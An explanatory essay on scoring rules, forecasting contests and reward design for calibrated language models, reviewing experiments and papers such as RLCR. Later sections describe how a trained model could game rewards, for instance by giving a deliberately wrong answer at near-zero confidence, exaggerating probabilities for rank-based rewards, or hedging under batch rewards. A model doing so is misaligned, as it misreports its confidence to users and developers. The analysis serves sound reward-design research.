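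With three or more outcomes, risk aversion compresses the reported probabilities but does not necessarily move each one towards an equal share. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give an example with the log score in which a forecaster with beliefs of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 does best by reporting about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51. The first probability starts below one third and rises above it. They also show that an employer who takes such reports at face value can reject a project when the forecaster is more optimistic about it and accept it when the forecaster is less optimistic. This cannot happen with a single yes-or-no event, because the forecaster then reports a higher probability when more optimistic.

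### Measuring the bias in people

An early experiment found very little of this shading. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, showed 21 subjects series of 20 coin tosses. Each series was equally likely to come from a fair coin or from a false coin that repeated its previous outcome 70% of the time. Subjects reported the probability that the coin was false and were paid under a quadratic scoring rule.

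The subjects then made nine choices, each among the same 21 pairs of payments for reports of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. This time a ten-sided die decided the outcome, so they knew the probability. A subject who picks the payments for a 70% report when the true chance is 80% would presumably also report 70% when believing 80%. Sonnemans and Offerman used the nine choices to draw a curve from each subject's beliefs to their reports, then inverted it to correct the subject's reports about the coins.

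They left out three subjects whose curves went down in places. For the other 18, the corrected probability differed from the reported one by 3.6 percentage points on average, and by 5 points or less in 79% of decisions. The average report was 60.8% and the average corrected belief was 60.3%. An ideal reasoner would have averaged 45.9%, so errors of judgement, which no payment rule can remove, were far larger than any distortion from the payments. The sample is small, but these results give little reason to think risk aversion is a major source of error.

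In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) extended the correction to people who don't maximise expected utility. They had 93 subjects report on events with known probabilities between 0.05 and 1, again under the quadratic score, and used the resulting curves to correct later reports about the performance of stocks. The uncorrected reports often violated additivity, the rule that the probability that either of two exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. The correction reduced these violations but did not eliminate them, so some of them came from the beliefs themselves.

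Subjects also reported exactly one half 15.3% of the time. Given the known probabilities, honest reports would have been one half 5% of the time, and smooth risk aversion can't explain the excess. A report of one half pays 0.75 whatever happens. Suppose a subject treats 0.75 as the normal payment and feels a shortfall twice as strongly as an equal gain. Moving the report slightly above one half, by d, then gains about d with probability p and loses about d, felt as 2d, with probability 1 − p. This is worthwhile only if p is above two thirds. By symmetry, every belief between one third and two thirds leads to a report of one half, and a correction curve that is flat over that range can't recover the belief.

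### Paying in lottery tickets

Experimenters can avoid the considerable work of measuring everyone's curve by paying in chances of winning a prize instead of money. The statistician Cedric Smith suggested such payments in 1961, and Allen applied the idea to the probability of a single event in 1987. Hossain and Okui generalized it to means, medians and whole distributions in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009).

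For a yes-or-no event, the experimenter computes the squared gap between report and outcome, draws a random number evenly between 0 and 1, and awards the prize if the gap is smaller than the number. The chance of the prize is then 1 minus the squared gap, which is the quadratic score s. If winning leaves the subject with A and losing leaves B, expected utility is

s · u(A) + (1 − s) · u(B) = u(B) + s · (u(A) − u(B)).

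This is linear in s however curved u is, because only two payoffs are possible and the shape of u between them doesn't matter. A subject with a belief of 0.8 has an 84.0% chance of the prize after an honest report and an 83.6% chance after a report of 0.74, so even the forecaster with square-root utility now does best by being honest. Sandroni and Shmaya apply the same principle to Prelec's "truth serum", a payment scheme for opinions that no outcome will ever confirm.

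The argument requires the weak condition that subjects prefer a higher overall chance of the better prize. Hossain and Okui show that this condition can hold even for people who misjudge how much a given chance is worth. The argument fails if the subject has another stake in the event. An earlier experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) also cast doubt on paying subjects in lottery tickets, since they behaved less like risk-neutral agents than when paid in money.

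Hossain and Okui therefore ran their own comparison. At Hokkaido University, 153 students saw the mix of colours in an urn of 100 balls and reported the chance that a randomly drawn ball would or would not be a given colour. After ten practice rounds, each student played one round for money under the quadratic score and one for a lottery prize. An honest reporter would have earned the same on average in both. Reports were closer to the true probability with the lottery. In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated the mean of a quantity. Theory predicts that risk aversion does not bias reports in this task, even under the quadratic score, and the two rules did equally well.

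### Subjects who understood the incentives reported less honestly

Lottery payment soon became the preferred method in experimental economics. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked whether people reported honestly because of its incentives. They told subjects the exact probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability, with an $8 prize at stake. Since subjects knew the correct answer, any other report was false.

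Each treatment had about 60 subjects and used the same payments. All subjects read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the prize. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for every report they considered, a second got a calculator that combined those chances into one overall chance, and a third saw no numbers about the payments. The last column of the table gives the share of reports that erred toward one half when the true probability was not one half.

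| Information about payments | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 0.5 | Of these reports, wrong towards the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact chances and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Another group learned the payments gradually from feedback after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In the first group, false reports missed by 17 points on average.

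Risk aversion does not explain the result. The lottery removes its effect in theory, and Danz and colleagues found that subjects' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict false reports. The table of payments gives people a reason to move their reports towards 50%. With a true probability of 0.8 for red, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Lowering the report to 0.7 changes these to 91% and 51%. Gaining 15 points on blue for a loss of five on red looks attractive to anyone who doesn't weight the two colours by their probabilities, and the mistake lowers the overall chance of winning by only one point, worth 8 cents. Some subjects said they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

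A subject who dislikes the unevenness between 96% and 36% has the same curved-utility problem as before, but with chances of winning in place of money. The expected-utility formula above is valid only for people who first combine the two chances into one. When the calculator did this for them, reports no longer leaned towards the centre, but many were still false. In a separate test, Danz and colleagues asked people only to choose among the pairs of chances, without asking about their beliefs. The large majority did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance.

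The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men's greater overconfidence helped explain why they entered tournaments more often. They found the same result when subjects saw no numbers about the belief payments. When subjects saw the numbers, the gender gap in reported confidence disappeared, although men still entered more often. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre using the original paper's data, with no new subjects.

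None of this contradicts Hossain and Okui, who compared lottery tickets with money, not with telling subjects nothing about the payments. But it weakens the usual interpretation of older experiments, in which economists attributed the bunching of reports towards one half to risk aversion. It also suggests that the most honest subjects were following an instruction they trusted, since everyone had the same incentives. Incentives may be unnecessary in easy tasks. In a second experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman, subjects paid a flat fee worked about as hard and estimated about as well as subjects given quadratic payments. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison of several methods by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who concluded that the theoretically sound ones do not always produce better data than simply asking.

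### When only the best score wins

Most forecasters outside laboratories compete for rank. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave the title of "superforecaster" to its top 2%, and the website Kaggle ranks machine-learning models by their accuracy on hidden data. When only first place wins a prize, extra points help a contestant only if they lift the contestant past the best rival.

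*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters, who believe its probability is 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting anything above 0.9 instead, the first forecaster wins if the event happens, and so expects an 80% chance of the prize. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) finds more generally that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1.

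Adding more questions does not quickly solve the problem. Suppose ten contestants forecast ten independent events, and all of them correctly believe that each event has an 80% chance. If everyone reports honestly, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one contestant instead reports 0.9 throughout while the others stay honest, that contestant's expected total falls from 8.4 to 8.3, but they have a 38% chance of beating everyone else, which happens whenever at least nine of the events occur. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes this same incentive to give up some average score for more variance, and notes that it applies to machine-learning contests too.

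Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, has described optimising his submission for the prize. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. The organisers had no way of knowing what he thought each team's chances were.

However, a top prize doesn't always reward extreme reports. A contestant who is ahead with one question left and knows what the only serious rival will report can secure the prize by reporting the same thing. Witkowski and colleagues give another exception, in which three people predict a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all of them say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them moves to just below 0.5, that person wins almost half the time, but moving all the way to 0 wins only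 a quarter of the time. The best report depends on the rivals' reports, and exaggeration is the most common result.

### A contest that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly best only if it chooses the winner partly at random. If the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner, the contest has only finitely many possible results. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest report must sometimes do as well as the honest one.

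Their solution, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), draws the winner at random. With n contestants and one event, each contestant's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The score must be strictly proper and lie between 0 and 1, which excludes the log score. The contestants' chances of winning add up to one. A contestant's report can't change the others' scores, so contestants can raise their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score. Dividing each score by the total would also make the chances add up to one, but the total depends on the outcome, which undermines the incentive to report honestly, much as GRPO's division does.

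In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning from an honest report and 49.4% from a report of 0.95. Honesty is best, but the winner is now chosen almost at random. The problem is worse with more contestants. Among n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 would win at most 2% of the time. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that makes honesty optimal is better at picking the more accurate forecaster.

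Their second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1. Honest reporting remains the best strategy if contestants believe the events are unrelated, so that news about one would not change their view of another.

I-ELF can require many events. Suppose events are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always reports 0.8 while another always reports 0.9. Comparing total scores identifies the better forecaster with 95% probability after about 170 events. I-ELF needs about 27,000 events for the same confidence, because it gives the better forecaster only a 50.5% chance of winning each lottery. The gap narrows when the forecasters differ more, but turning scores into lottery results always discards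 information. The theorems also assume that contestants maximise their overall chance of winning, an assumption that most of Danz and colleagues' subjects violated.

### Where curvature can enter training

Ordinary policy-gradient training is risk-neutral because its updates, on average, follow the gradient of expected reward. A model trained this way on the quadratic score has no incentive to move its reported probabilities towards one half or to make them more extreme, unless the developer or the model itself makes the objective nonlinear in the score.

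A developer who rewards only scores above some high threshold encourages exaggeration, just as a bonus for reporting at least 0.9 when the event happens does. Rewards based on rank have a similar effect. In the earlier example, a model samples the reports 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on questions where the answer is yes 70% of the time. If only the best-scoring report in the group earns a reward, 0.9 wins whenever the answer is yes and 0.5 wins whenever it is no. The honest report, 0.7, never wins, so training eliminates it.

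In ELF, a contestant's chance of winning is, apart from a constant and a scale factor, their own score minus the average of the others' scores. RLOO uses the same difference to compare sampled answers. Contest organisers need the lottery because they have only one prize to give, but a developer can give fractional rewards directly. Rewarding a model by lottery would leave the average update unchanged but make individual updates noisier. For an honest report of 0.7, a reward of 1 with probability equal to the quadratic score, and 0 otherwise, has about five times the variance of the score.

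Choosing the best of several trained models is a contest even if the models have no information about the selection. With ten independent events that each have an 80% chance, a model that always gives 0.9 outscores one that honestly gives 0.8 38% of the time. With 100 events, this happens about 8% of the time. A single choice on a large test set therefore does little harm, although a hundred questions that all depend on the same election are closer to one question than to a hundred. Repeated selection on small test sets is riskier, because each round can favour models that were overconfident and lucky, and the developer then builds on them.

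Developers who want a model to avoid bad outcomes may train it on the average of its worst results. Applied to each forecast separately, this objective pushes reports towards 0.5. If an event has an 80% chance and the objective is the average score in the worst 20% of cases, then for any report above 0.5 the worst cases are those where the event does not happen. The best report is 0.5, which guarantees a score of 0.75. This would hide the probabilities that a cautious decision-maker needs, even though caution may be sensible when choosing actions.

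A model could still have picked up an attitude to risk from its training text or from earlier training. This matters if the model deliberately chooses its report based on the score it expects. Offering a language model hypothetical gambles shows how it chooses between stated sums of money, but those choices are relevant to its forecasts only if it treats a score like money and adjusts its reports accordingly.

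A researcher could adapt the urn experiments into a more direct test by telling a model that the chance of a red urn is 80%, asking for that chance, and changing only the description of the payment. An honest model would answer 80% every time. A risk-averse score-maximiser would move towards 50% for quadratic payments in money but not for lottery tickets, while a model that imitated human subjects might move towards 50% for both. A model that reported more than 80% only when the prompt promised a prize for the top score would be trying to win that prize.

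## Forecasters who hedge across correlated questions

Forecasters usually answer many questions, which are often linked. If a recession starts, unemployment will probably rise and the governing party will probably lose votes. A forecaster might therefore shade one report so that it scores well when other rewards are low. This hedging doesn't help when the payer adds up the scores and the forecaster values every point equally.

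### Why adding up scores is safe

Suppose a forecaster reports r₁ to rₘ on m events with outcomes X₁ to Xₘ and earns the sum of the scores. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms are correlated:

E[S(r₁, X₁) + … + S(rₘ, Xₘ)] = E[S(r₁, X₁)] + … + E[S(rₘ, Xₘ)].

The expected total score is the sum of the expected scores on each question. Each of these depends only on one report and one event's probability, so under a strictly proper score the honest report is best for every question. Correlation changes how much the total varies but not its expected value, so it doesn't matter to a risk-neutral forecaster. Hedging across questions requires both correlation and a payoff that is not a plain sum of the scores, either because the forecaster's utility is nonlinear or because the payer rewards the questions jointly.

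### A stake in the event

In the simplest case, a question is correlated with the forecaster's other income. Suppose a forecaster with square-root utility believes that event A has a 50% chance, earns the quadratic score for forecasting it, and receives one extra unit if A happens. An honest report of 0.5 yields a total of 1.75 if A happens and 0.75 if it does not. A report of 0.414 yields 1.66 and 0.83. This lowers the expected score by less than 0.01 but raises the total in the outcome where the forecaster is poorer. The formula for curved utility, with the extra unit included in income, gives 0.414 as the best report.

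Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that under any proper score, a bonus paid if an event happens lowers a risk-averse forecaster's reported probability of that event, and a larger bonus lowers it further. Reducing the score payments, a common precaution, does not solve this. Suppose a forecaster with square-root utility and one unit of savings will receive another unit if the event happens, and believes its probability is 0.5. They report about 0.414 even when the score pays almost nothing, because a little extra money is worth more to them if the event doesn't happen.

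The distortion can be worse if the forecaster can also bet on the event. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds and the same forecaster has one unit to bet. The forecaster then reports exactly 0.5 for any belief from 0.5 to 0.66. If the report were higher, the forecaster could lower it slightly, bet slightly more, and end up richer whatever happened. The report therefore matches the bookmaker's odds, and only the size of the bet depends on the belief.

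The other income can also be the score on a second question. Suppose A has a 50% chance, B always happens if A does, and B happens half the time if A does not. B's probability is then 0.75, and the forecaster tends to score better on B when A happens. If the forecaster's utility is the square root of the sum of the two scores, the best reports are about 0.483 for A and 0.722 for B. The best report for A would be exactly 0.5 if the events were independent, so the error on A comes entirely from the correlation. The error is small because the score on B varies by much less than a full unit.

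### When people hedge

*Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people hedge between a game and a forecast about it. In the first experiment, a player could take a safe payoff of 10 or trust a second player, which paid 14 if the second player cooperated and 7 otherwise. Each of 60 subjects also guessed how many of nine others would cooperate, for a quadratic payment of up to 15. A subject who trusted could insure against betrayal by guessing a lower number than they expected.

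Half the subjects received both payments. The other half received one of the two, chosen at random and paid at double the rate, which removes the reason to hedge. The groups behaved almost identically. Sixteen of 30 subjects trusted when both tasks paid, and 17 of 30 did when only one paid. The average guesses of those who trusted were 6.13 and 6.18, respectively. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody mentioned hedging between the tasks.

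The second experiment made the hedge easy to see. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if their choices differed, 16 for X and 14 for Y. Each also guessed the other's choice and stated a confidence, earning up to 15 for a confident correct guess. A player who chose X and guessed with full confidence that the other would also choose X earned 15 if the guess was right and 16 if it was wrong. The guess payment was linear in confidence, which encouraged players to overstate their confidence, but Blanco and colleagues wanted to detect hedging rather than measure beliefs.

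| Behaviour | Both tasks paid (40 subjects) | One task paid at random (74 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently guessed the letter they chose themselves | 13 (32.5%) | 12 (16.2%) |
| Explained the hedge in the questionnaire | 15 (37.5%) | 2 (2.7%) |
| Did both | 11 (27.5%) | 0 |

The difference in the first row is borderline significant (p = 0.058 on one test and 0.048 on another), but the questionnaires leave little doubt that some subjects hedged deliberately. Others saw the hedge, expected their partners to use it, and chose Y to exploit this. Their guesses may have been honest, but the payment scheme had changed their beliefs. When Blanco and colleagues added a guess with a safe payment to a simpler version of the game, hedging almost disappeared, even though the hedge paid better than the safe guess. Apparently many subjects stopped looking for ways to avoid risk once they had found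 an obvious one.

Armantier and Treich found clearer effects with larger payments. In Burkina Faso in 2009, they asked 301 subjects, in seven groups, to report the probabilities of 30 dice events, which ranged from 3% to 90%. One randomly drawn event determined the payments. Subjects could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9, from the scoring rule, and two groups also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened.

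The bonus lowered reports for likely events, and the larger bonus lowered them more. Reports for the least likely events hardly changed. Without a bonus, reports were too high when the true probability was below about 48% and too low when it was above that. This crossing point was 43% with the small bonus and 39% with the large one. For risk-averse subjects, the predicted crossing point was 25% with the small bonus, and reports were predicted to be too low at every probability with the large one. The bonuses moved reports in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted.

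Two more groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event, at a return of two or four times the bet. They tended to bet heavily on likely events but reported lower probabilities for them than the group without bets or bonuses did. Their reports still rose with the true probability and did not settle at the odds of the bet. The two studies suggest that people hedge when the opportunity is obvious and the other stake is large, but less precisely than the theory predicts.

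### Contests whose questions share a cause

A single prize for the highest total score depends on all the questions together, and correlation between them gives contestants a much stronger incentive to exaggerate. If 100 questions all depend on one event with an 80% chance, such as the result of a national election, a contestant who always reports 0.9 beats an honest rival 80% of the time. If the questions depended on independent events, each with an 80% chance, that contestant would win only about 8% of the time. Adding questions protects honest forecasters only if it adds independent information.

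*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with distinct but correlated questions. A hidden coin toss sets the chance of every event to either 1/4 or 3/4, and the events are then independent. Nobody knows the result of the toss, so the honest report is 1/2 for every event. One rival reports 1/4 on everything and another reports 3/4. The honest forecaster averages 0.75 per question and each rival only 0.69, but with many questions one of the rivals almost always wins, so the contest rewards betting on one scenario.

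Contestants far ahead have the opposite incentive, even when events are independent. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) consider one forecaster who knows that each event's probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, while the rivals know nothing and report 0.5. If the expert reports honestly, they win only if the more likely outcome occurs on more than 70% of the questions. Moderating every report to 0.7 or 0.3 lowers that threshold to 60%. Monroe and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is not stable here, however many questions there are. The incentive to moderate is tiny, though, since with 32 questions it cuts the expert's chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000.

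Correlation can also encourage dishonest reports in contests designed to reward honesty. I-ELF, which gives the prize to whoever wins the most single-event lotteries, guarantees an incentive for honesty only if contestants believe the events are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 questions all depend on one event, which you think has an 80% chance, and your only rival reports 0.9 throughout. If you report 0.8 and the event doesn't happen, you win each lottery with probability 58.5% and are almost certain to win the contest. Reporting 0.88 throughout makes you less likely to win in that case but more likely to win if the event happens, which raises your overall chance of winning from about 34% to 53%.

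Forecasters still have an incentive to report honestly under ELF, however the events are correlated, if it holds its lottery on one randomly drawn event, but it still picks the winner almost at random. Witkowski and colleagues also show that no contest can reliably identify the best forecaster if all the questions are copies of one event, because the outcomes contain too little information.

Frongillo and colleagues propose a way to pick a winner that tolerates limited correlation between questions. Each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of a small constant times their total score. Because the constant is small, this chance responds almost linearly to each score, so the best reports are nearly honest. With ten contestants, their theorem requires about 295,000 questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best,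 even if no questions are strongly linked. It requires 100 times as many if the questions come in linked blocks of ten. Outcomes outside a question's block must also shift its probability by less than half a percentage point, which a national swing in an election could easily exceed. These are sufficient conditions, so the mechanism may work with far fewer questions.

*No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends I-ELF to contests with many rounds. Under its mechanisms, honest reporting remains strictly the best strategy for forecasters who plan ahead.

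### Paying for one question, or for all of them at once

Drawing one question at random and paying only for that one removes hedging between questions. Expected utility becomes

(1/m) · E[u(S(r₁, X₁))] + … + (1/m) · E[u(S(rₘ, Xₘ))],

which is a sum again, so the best report on one question no longer depends on the others. In the example with A and B, the forecaster now reports exactly 0.5 for A. The report for B gets worse, falling from 0.722 to 0.694, because the score on A no longer cushions a bad result on B. Paying for the drawn question with a chance of a prize instead of money removes this remaining distortion, at least in theory.

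To prevent hedging, the random draw that decides what gets paid has to cover every payment that depends on the event. Armantier and Treich paid for one event in 30, which prevented hedging between events, but they paid that event's score and bonus together, so subjects could still hedge between those two. Blanco and colleagues included both the game and the guess about the other player in the draw. A few subjects still made sure they would be right in exactly one of the two tasks, because they preferred a known 50% chance of being paid to relying on their guess.

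Another remedy is to ask for the joint distribution and give it a single score. For A and B, the forecaster would report probabilities for the four combinations of outcomes. The forecaster then has no second score to hedge with, and has a reason to think about the correlation, which separate scores do not reward. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten yes-or-no questions to more than a million for 20. The log score makes this easier, because the log of a joint probability is the sum of the logs of successive conditional probabilities. A forecaster can give the probability of A, then the probability of B given what happened with A, and so on. Joint scoring does not correct for curved utility, and in a winner-take-all contest the forecaster can still gain by misreporting the joint distribution.

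Payers can also separate the rewards by giving the forecasting task to people with no stake in the outcome. Short of that, an experimenter can ask a player about the whole group instead of their own partner, which weakens the correlation between the player's two payments. Neither method helps with stakes that the payer can't see. Armantier and Treich cite a proof by Karni and Safra (1995) that unbiased elicitation is impossible in that case, even if the payer knows the forecaster's utility function.

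### Batch rewards for trained models

These experiments tested people, so they do not show how readily a language model would hedge. But the additivity result implies that ordinary policy-gradient training on each forecast's own score, as in AlphaBet, gives no incentive to hedge, however correlated the training questions are.

Rewarding a batch of forecasts as a whole can give a model an incentive to misstate its probabilities. If the model is rewarded only when the batch's average score beats a benchmark, correlated questions favour betting on one scenario. If the reward is the average profit from forecasts divided by its variability, a ratio investors use to compare funds, the model benefits from errors that offset one another. This ratio may be a sensible basis for choosing trades, but if software converts the model's stated probabilities directly into trades, the model can improve the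 portfolio by misstating them.

The model also has to be able to learn to hedge. It can coordinate its answers when one prompt contains several linked questions. Even when it sees each question separately, a batch reward can teach it to shade whole classes of forecasts, as long as similar links recur across batches. The urn test from the previous section would also detect deliberate hedging if the prompt asked about both A and B. An honest model would report 0.5 and 0.75 whether the reward stated in the prompt was the sum of the scores, one score drawn at random, or a prize for a high total.

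Correlation can also distort incentives through normalisation. Suppose a developer replaces GRPO's division by each group's spread with division by the spread across a batch of 100 questions, and the model's reports cluster around 0.7. If the questions are unrelated and the reports are accurate, about 70 events happen in each batch, so the divisor barely changes and the incentives stay nearly proper. If all 100 depend on whether a recession starts, the divisor is 7/3 times as large without a recession as with one. The same imbalance made GRPO's forecasters overconfident.

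## Models trained to state confidence in their own answers

In the cases so far, someone else chose the events and the forecaster chose only the probabilities. A language model that answers a question and states its chance of being right chooses both. The event is that its answer is correct, so changing the answer changes the event. The model may not be able to find an answer to a hard question that it is confident in, but it can always give one that is certain to be wrong. If it is rewarded only for accurate confidence, it can give such an answer, state a confidence of zero, and get a perfect score.

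Developers want stated confidence because the standard reward for reasoning models, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, encourages guessing. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know". In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed a replacement called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. Apart from a constant, this is a bonus for correctness plus the quadratic score.

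### When a wrong answer earns more

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. As in Chandak and colleagues' system, p is still the best confidence to state when there is a correctness bonus, so only the choice of answer can go wrong.

Suppose the reward is a bonus of 1 for correctness plus the log score, in natural logarithms. An honest model then expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

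With p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence near zero, which earns almost exactly 0. An honest attempt earns more only if its chance of being right is above about 0.65.

If a model honestly states its probability p of being right, its expected reward under RLCR is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is never negative and rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. Doubling the weight on the squared gap changes the expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5.

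| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared gap | Correctness minus twice the squared gap | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong, confidence near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The problem comes from the predictability term, p(1 − p) for the quadratic score, which is a smaller penalty when an event is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. The bonus has to be large enough to make certain failure unattractive. If the squared gap has a weight k greater than 1, giving up is best when the chance of a correct answer is below 1 − 1/k, which is one third for a weight of 1.5. A developer might want this in medicine, for instance, where "I don't know" can be better than a poor guess.

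### The theorem behind RLCR

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, the expected value of their reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. They also prove that, among answers with honest confidences, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

The first result holds for every proper score. The second holds only if the bonus for a right answer is at least as large as the maximum extra penalty a right answer can receive compared with a wrong one stated with the same confidence. For the squared gap, that maximum is 1, at a confidence of zero, where a right answer loses 1 and a wrong answer loses nothing, so RLCR's bonus of 1 is just large enough. For the log score, the extra penalty at confidence q is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

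To derive the condition, suppose the model improves its answer, raising p by a small amount d. Its stated confidence was already optimal, so adjusting it makes almost no difference. The expected reward therefore changes by about d times the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both at confidence p. If that difference is negative, a slightly better answer earns less. With the log score and a bonus of 1, this happens for p below 0.27. Between 0.27 and 0.65, a slightly better answer earns more, but giving up earns more still.

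The theorem identifies the best answer but does not guarantee a strong incentive to look for it. Because p² is almost flat near zero, raising the chance of being right from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to RLCR's expected reward, compared with 0.10 when only correctness is rewarded.

### How RLCR performed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on two sets of questions. The first was 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The second set was 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They trained the model using GRPO, without dividing by the spread of rewards.

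The table compares the model before training, after training on correctness alone, and after RLCR. It also includes a separate classifier of the same size, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
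| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and made the stated confidence far more useful. The classifier is a fairer comparison than the correctness-only model, which was not trained to state a confidence and nearly always gave one above 0.9. RLCR roughly matched the classifier without a second model. On maths, though, the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, giving a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, against 67% for RLCR.

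Most of the benefit came from the reward, not from asking the model to write an analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also reduced the error of two other models trained on the HotpotQA questions, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

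Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions. Across six other datasets, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model and 0.24 for the classifier. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one unfamiliar question, the model's confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 1. Such confidences can't all be honest probabilities, even though the reward makes honesty optimal.

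### Which rewards serve both aims

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out every smooth reward that encourages both accurate answers and honest confidence. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that a reward serves both aims exactly when it meets three conditions:

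- c · f′(c) + (1 − c) · g′(c) = 0 at every c, so a model whose answer has chance c of being right gains nothing from a small change in its stated confidence.
- As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- At confidences near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition rules out giving up. The gap between f and g is smallest near zero, so a developer only has to check it there. The plain correctness reward meets all three conditions only weakly, because it does not depend on the stated confidence. If f always rises and g always falls, as in RLCR, honesty and best effort are strictly optimal.

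Tan and colleagues also show how to build such rewards from a quiz that Adam Kalai and colleagues had proposed. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold announced in advance. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%. The reward is a weighted total of the model's scores on many such quizzes with different thresholds. A model that states a confidence c answers in every quiz with a threshold below c and declines in the rest. If it overstates its confidence, it answers in quizzes where its expected score is negative, and if it understates its confidence, it skips quizzes where its expected score is positive. A deliberately wrong answer can't earn more than 0 in any quiz.

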